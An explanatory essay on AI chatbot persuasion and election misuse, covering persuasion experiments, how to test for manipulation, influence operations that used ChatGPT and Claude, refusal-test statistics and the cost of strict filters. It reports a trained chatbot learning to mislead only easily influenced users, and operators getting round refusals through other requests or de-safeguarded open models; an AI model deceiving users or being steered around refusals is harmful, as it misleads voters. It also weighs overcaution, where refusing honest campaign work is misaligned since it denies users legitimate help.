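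Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match). Asking users whether a chatbot misled them is therefore a poor test of manipulation.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the chatbot by about 21 pence. Donations are better evidence of changed behaviour than stated intentions, because participants gave up real money, but giving away part of a small bonus is much easier than changing a vote.

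### How long the effects last

In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in their later study in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

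A chatbot's influence therefore fades considerably, but some of it can outlast a campaign. A conversation on the day before an election could affect a vote even if its effect soon faded. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or whether people would get used to the arguments.

### A slant that nobody requested

The chatbots in these experiments had instructions to persuade. But a voter who asks a chatbot an ordinary question may get a slanted answer without knowing that anyone wanted to influence her.

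*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) tested whether a politically biased model could sway US Democrats and Republicans. Participants interacted with a liberal, conservative or neutral model, without knowing which. In one experiment they formed opinions on unfamiliar political topics, and in the other they allocated a budget. Both their opinions and their budgets moved towards the model's bias, whichever party they supported.

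The comparison group also talked with an AI, but a neutral one, so the difference between groups should come from the slant. However, the researchers built the slant in on purpose, so the experiment is closer to the consultant's fake "neutral voting assistant" than to a bias that a model picked up by accident. Opinions on unfamiliar topics are also probably easier to change than a long-held party preference.

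*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) examined the leanings that models already had. In a simulated vote, 18 models preferred the Democratic nominee for president to the Republican. The preference was stronger in models trained to follow instructions than in their original versions. Like a political questionnaire, a simulated vote doesn't show what a model would write to users. But the researchers also ran experiments with voters, which Hackenburg and colleagues cite as evidence that conversations with general-purpose chatbots can shift political views.

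People may resist a slant if they know about it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics over three rounds of conversation. It was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. This supports disclosing a chatbot's political instructions. But ChatGPT was arguing for the consensus among economists, so the people who distrusted it were also less likely to accept a correction.

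### What an average shift leaves out

Most of these experiments report how far the average opinion moved. That number can't establish manipulation, and it can also hide it.

Suppose two chatbots each raise renters' support for Measure 4 by six points, one by correcting the false belief that the measure would abolish their rent cap, and the other by falsely claiming that it would give them a tax rebate. Measuring only the average shift in support would not reveal that the second chatbot deceived people and the first did not.

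A flattering chatbot could also move supporters of the measure 10 points up and an equal number of opponents 10 points down. The average wouldn't change, but the two sides would be 20 points further apart.

An average also hides what happens to small groups. In the training experiment by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to mislead only the 2% of simulated users who were easy to influence. If a real chatbot moved 2% of voters by 50 points and did not affect anyone else, the average would rise by one point (0.02 × 50). In an experiment with 1,000 people per group and a typical spread of 30 points between individuals, chance alone could produce a difference of about 2.6 points either way, so a one-point rise would not stand out.

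Finding no effect on people doesn't rule out manipulation either. If a chatbot tried to make a voter feel guilty and failed, Akbulut and colleagues would still count the attempt as process harm.

### How to design a sound test

A test that can distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion needs several measurements. For a chatbot that answers questions about Measure 4, it could work as follows:

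1. **Assign people at random to three groups.** One group talks with the chatbot under test. Another gets accurate facts about both sides from a chatbot that uses a similar style and length. The last group talks with a chatbot about something unrelated, such as gardening.
2. **Measure beliefs and behaviour before and after.** Ask people whether they support the measure, but also what they think it would do. Then offer a real choice, such as giving part of a bonus to either campaign.
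3. **Check every claim for truth, and look for missing facts.** People should review a sample of the grader model's judgements.
4. **Tell some participants how the chatbot was trying to influence them**, and let them revise their opinions. People who received good reasons should have less cause to change their minds back.
5. **Ask everyone again after several weeks or months.**

Comparing the factual group with the gardening group shows the effect of information, and comparing the tested chatbot with the factual one shows what the tested chatbot's approach adds. That added effect could still come from honest one-sided argument, so researchers need the claim checks to interpret it. To learn whether a particular technique works, they should also randomize which conversations include it instead of relying on correlations.

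Akbulut and colleagues measured beliefs and behaviour and counted manipulative techniques. However, they compared the chatbots with cards that presented arguments for one side and differed in format as well as content, so the comparison can't separate the effect of manipulation from that of an interactive conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues checked claims, measured real donations and followed up with participants, but their control conversation was about an unrelated topic. Their results can show how persuasive a chatbot was, but not how much of the effect accurate information alone would have produced.

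Researchers who expose people to false claims about an election should correct those claims before the session ends, but a later survey then measures the effect of the correction as well as the original effect. They could instead use claims about an invented ballot measure in an invented city, so that nobody votes based on a false belief from the study. This is safer but less realistic, since people have no loyalties or earlier opinions about a measure that doesn't exist.

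### Do paid participants exaggerate the effect?

Critics can object that paid participants give a chatbot far more attention than most voters would. Akbulut and colleagues required at least five exchanges, and the political conversations in the 2026 study lasted a median of 14 minutes. A voter can delete an unwanted campaign message in a second. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the long, dense conversations that work best may be the hardest to achieve outside a survey.

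The comparison with video adverts has the same weakness. Adverts reach people who did not ask for them, while the chatbot's larger effect applies only to people who agreed to talk. If 5% of voters have a persuasive conversation and each moves by 12.9 points on the opinion scale, the average shift across all voters is about 0.6 points. If each moves by the 1.9 points that remained months later, the average is about 0.1 points.

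Some of the evidence goes against the objection. Participants in the 2025 experiments could stop after two exchanges and still receive their fee, but on average they continued for seven. People who were only giving the answer they thought researchers wanted would probably not have kept a changed opinion for months. Participants in the experiments by Lin and colleagues also knew that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, which may have made them more guarded than people who think they are getting neutral information.

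The objection is therefore strongest for campaign chatbots that have to find an audience. It is weaker for the general-purpose assistants people already consult, because users start those conversations themselves and may return many times. But those assistants aren't usually instructed to persuade, so the large effects in these experiments don't directly apply to them. The most informative next study would randomly vary a small slant in an assistant that volunteers use over several weeks, then compare their opinions and knowledge of the candidates.

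## Refusing deceptive campaign work and helping with legitimate work

The chatbots in the persuasion experiments argued for a side because researchers told them to. In real elections, candidates and campaign volunteers give chatbots similar instructions. So do people who run influence operations, which are coordinated, deceptive efforts to sway opinion or an election. A developer wants its model to help the campaigns without helping the influence operations, but requests from the two can look almost the same.

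### Requests that differ in one detail

In each row of this table (the examples are invented), a model should help with one request and refuse the other:

| Legitimate request | Deceptive request |
|---|---|
| "Write a two-minute speech attacking my opponent's vote to cut the bus budget." | "Write a quotation in which my opponent admits that a car company paid for his vote." |
| "Write a text reminding my neighbours to vote on Tuesday 3 November." | "Write a text telling my neighbours that voting has moved to Wednesday 4 November." |

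The two requests in each row share a topic and many words, so a filter for words such as "vote" would block both or neither. The model has to recognize when a user is asking it to invent a confession or a polling date.

*Election Integrity Recommendations for Generative AI Developers* (Harper, 2024), written for the US nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, recommends running classifiers on both the user's request and the model's answer. Checking the answer could catch a false polling date even if the request looked innocent.

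Other deceptive requests contain nothing false. For example, a user might ask a chatbot to polish an article about the conflict between the United States and Iran and draft an email pitching it to an editor. Freelance journalists do this every day, but an operation that OpenAI traced to Iran also did it, using the names of seven invented journalists. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) reports that about a dozen outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 of the operation's articles between July 2025 and October 2026.

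A single request rarely reveals who is asking, how many similar requests that person has made, or what will happen to the text. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Kenyan operator who had Claude write political posts in batches of exactly 50 and make them look like spontaneous comments. The operator used the same template to advertise shops. An advertiser may also want 50 natural-sounding drafts and publish only the best one, so neither the number of posts nor their style proves deception.

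### What investigators add

A company has more information than its model because it can compare conversations across an account and look for the results online. OpenAI (2025) says its approach focuses on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

The largest network of fake news sites in Anthropic's report shows why this helps. Its operator used Claude to write articles and rewrite real journalists' stories for about 70 sites that posed as independent local newsrooms. Rewriting a news story is an ordinary task, but the account had asked for opposite political slants on the same stories. Investigators also found that the sites shared hosting and had published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. They traced the network to a French advertising agency.

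Harmless requests can also lead investigators to an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting a supposed research institute. OpenAI then found that 34 of the 36 articles it examined on the institute's website were copied from elsewhere. A separate Russian operation used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for its own managers. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, says in KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that this shortcut helped get the operators caught.

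Account monitoring has limits. An operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, which makes a pattern harder to see. Anthropic can often see an operation being planned but not what happens after publication, so it depends on other companies and researchers. OpenAI supplied the tip that led to the Kenyan case. Monitoring also requires companies to examine what customers write about politics. OpenAI says it has privacy safeguards and clear review processes, but outsiders largely can't verify this.

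### How Claude did in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's April 2026 election test measured whether models refuse harmful requests and help with legitimate ones. It used 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to produce election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 had a perfect score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 99.8%, which is about one error, but Anthropic does not say whether it helped with a harmful request or refused a legitimate one.

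Including legitimate requests is the best feature of this test. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the harmful half but 0% on the legitimate half, so it could not pass.

A perfect score does not prove that the model never fails. If Opus failed on 1% of harmful requests, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent attempts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate with these requests is therefore about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives a quick estimate of this bound.

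A model that fails on one harmful request in 200 would still get a perfect score in about 22% of such tests. Anthropic would need to test about 3,000 harmful requests without a failure to lower the upper bound to 0.1%. The same calculation applies to the legitimate half, so Opus could be wrongly refusing up to about 1% of similar campaign requests. For Sonnet, the upper bound is about 1.6% in whichever half contained the error.

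Even these bounds hold only for requests like those in the test. Anthropic based its prompts on how people talk to Claude about elections, which makes them more realistic, but 300 prompts that resemble one another provide less evidence than 300 varied ones. People who run influence operations can also keep using the kinds of requests that work and drop the others, so they may succeed more often than the test's average.

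### Longer conversations and autonomous campaigns

In Anthropic's step-by-step simulations of influence operations, Opus scored 94% and Sonnet 90%. These tests left out some of the monitoring and instructions that protect the public product, so they may underestimate its defences.

The announcement doesn't give the number of simulations, which makes the scores hard to interpret. If there were 50 per model, Opus's true rate could be from about 83% to 99%, and its lead over Sonnet could easily be due to chance. With 500, the range would be about 92% to 96%. The failures could also vary widely in severity, from polishing one fake profile to planning a whole campaign.

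Before releasing Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, a more capable model, Anthropic tested for the first time whether its models could plan and run an influence campaign from start to finish without human prompting. With training and safeguards in place, its latest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards to measure what the models could do, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks.

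Anthropic judged that both models would still need substantial human direction in practice. It doesn't report the number of tasks or the exact completion rates, so others can't use this test to measure progress. But the comparison shows that the models failed to run campaigns mostly because they refused, not because they lacked the ability.

### Refusals that did not stop an operation

According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

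The refusal may still have delayed the operators, and the later request gave OpenAI evidence of what they were doing. The campaign achieved little in any case. Its most-viewed picture on one art site had 108 views, and according to the user's report, social media platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts within days.

Claude also refused some of the work in a commercial operation aimed at Malaysian voters. Anthropic linked the operation to a technology company in Istanbul that sold political influence as a service. Its platform combined census data with millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies, and it managed about 1,000 fake accounts. Claude identified one document as political defamation and objected, but the operators continued building the platform through other requests until Anthropic banned the account.

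A test that scores each request separately would count Claude's objection as a success, even though the operators still got much of what they wanted. A better measure would be how much of the whole operation the model helped complete.

### How many people the operations reached

Investigators rate the spread of influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Category 1 means the content stayed within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider public exposure. The table lists ratings from the 2026 reports by Anthropic and OpenAI, including OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

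| Operation | Main use of the AI model | Category | Evidence of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan political posts | Writing posts | 1 | None beyond the network |
| Chinese posts about US technology and tariffs | Writing comments and drawing cartoons | 1 | Little or no engagement |
| Malaysian election platform | Building software and writing false dossiers | 2 | No spread to real communities |
| About 70 fake news sites | Writing and rewriting 8,913 or more articles | 2 | Little engagement with most articles |
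| Russian research institute | Writing promotional posts | 3, lower end | Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers |
| Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic | Writing scripts and posts | 4 | Daily FM broadcasts |
| Russian operation in Latin America | Writing internal reports | 5 | Public comment by politicians in several countries |

Producing more text did not bring a larger audience. The fake news sites published thousands of articles that hardly anyone engaged with, while the operation with the widest reach used relatively little AI. Its operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed many Poles. According to KJZZ, after a Polish news report about one event, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who professed support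 for Bandera from entry.

The number of people who see a post may depend more on the account that posts it than on the text. In another Russian-linked operation, ChatGPT wrote seven short posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

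None of these reports measures whether the operations changed anyone's opinion or vote. The operators' own figures are unreliable because operators want to impress managers or clients. According to CNA, for example, the Russians in Latin America asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for. The table also includes only operations that the companies discovered and chose to publish, so its low ratings can't show that AI-assisted influence generally fails.

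### What other companies publish

OpenAI has published regular reports on covert operations since February 2024, but its 2026 election statement contains no scores for refusing misuse or for helping with legitimate campaign work. Anthropic publishes such scores as well as investigations. Google has a threat intelligence team, but Tech Policy Press found in June 2026 that Google's recent bulletin on influence operations mentioned no campaigns that used the company's own generative AI. Google may have found none, or it may not have reported them there. A company with fewer published cases is therefore not necessarily safer.

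Ahmed and colleagues and Kowal and colleagues independently tested related behaviour, but neither study measured how often models refuse honest campaign work.

Outside testers could use matched pairs like those at the start of this section, and count separately the deceptive requests a model answers and the honest ones it refuses. People who have worked on small campaigns should help choose the honest requests. If testers rely only on the developer's policy to define legitimate work, the score will miss refusals of useful work that the policy forbids.

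### The cost of stricter filters

A classifier usually gives each request a score, and the company chooses the score at which it intervenes. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 election requests are deceptive. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Setting | Deceptive requests stopped | Deceptive requests missed | Honest requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 99% and wrongly blocks 1% | 99 | 1 | 999 |
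| Loose: catches 80% and wrongly blocks 0.1% | 80 | 20 | About 100 |

The strict setting stops 19 more deceptive requests and blocks about 900 more honest ones. It handles 99% of each kind correctly, but deceptive requests are so rare that more than nine in ten of the requests it blocks are honest. A company might reasonably accept these errors to stop false polling dates, which could keep people from voting, but they would be much harder to justify for speeches.

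Refusals, like the ban on targeted persuasion, probably hurt small campaigns more than large ones. In July 2024, Harper acknowledged that AI could help challengers compete with well-funded incumbents, but still recommended a short-term ban on campaign use because so little was known about how politicians would use these tools. That argument weakens as evidence about actual misuse accumulates.

OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messages is narrower, but it could still affect small groups. *Political Campaigning Restrictions* gives examples of forbidden work, including campaign emails and texts, and messages for separate groups of voters even if a person reviews each one. The restrictions apply to all users, and a volunteer who wants to text 200 neighbours about a candidate can't easily tell whether that counts as "scaled". A nonpartisan reminder to vote seems to fall outside the ban.

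Companies also have options between full help and refusal. OpenAI now turns requests for pictures of election interference into cartoon-like illustrations, which still allows satire but makes the result harder to mistake for a photograph. A chatbot could write a reminder to vote with the correct date and a link to the election office. It could also ask for the source of a quotation before putting it in a leaflet.

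Banning an account does more damage than refusing one message, especially in the last week of a campaign, so it should require stronger evidence. Harper recommends that companies take action against repeat offenders and let users appeal. A month-long appeal is of little use to someone whose election is days away, so companies would need a faster process during campaigns.

It probably makes the most sense for the model to refuse when the deception is plain from the request, and for investigators to look for fake accounts and mass production. This would let some deceptive material through at first, but it would avoid treating every volunteer who writes about a candidate as a suspect.

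### Openly available models

All these safeguards depend on the user going through the company's service. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as one from DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen family, and run it on their own computer. The developer then has no account to ban and no conversations to monitor, and users can remove the refusals that training put in place.

Influence operations already use open models. The status reports that the Chinese user brought to ChatGPT described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run models, including DeepSeek and Qwen. Operators can also use different models for different tasks, so a refusal from one company may only send them elsewhere. The Chinese campaigns about US technology policy still used ChatGPT when open models were available, and OpenAI could not determine why.

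Safeguards on commercial models still matter as long as operators prefer those models or need abilities that open ones lack. Anthropic's autonomous tests suggest that this protection could weaken, because an open model as capable as Opus 4.7 could run much of a campaign once someone removed its refusals. Watermarks help only partly. OpenAI adds hidden marks to its images so that people can check their origin, but Tech Policy Press notes that a determined user can remove them, and an operator with an open model need not add any.

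The best remaining chance to stop material from open models comes when someone tries to distribute it. Social media platforms can look for networks of fake accounts whichever model wrote the posts, as they did with the campaign against Takaichi. Editors can check that a freelance journalist exists before publishing their article, which might have stopped the Iranian operation without any change to ChatGPT.
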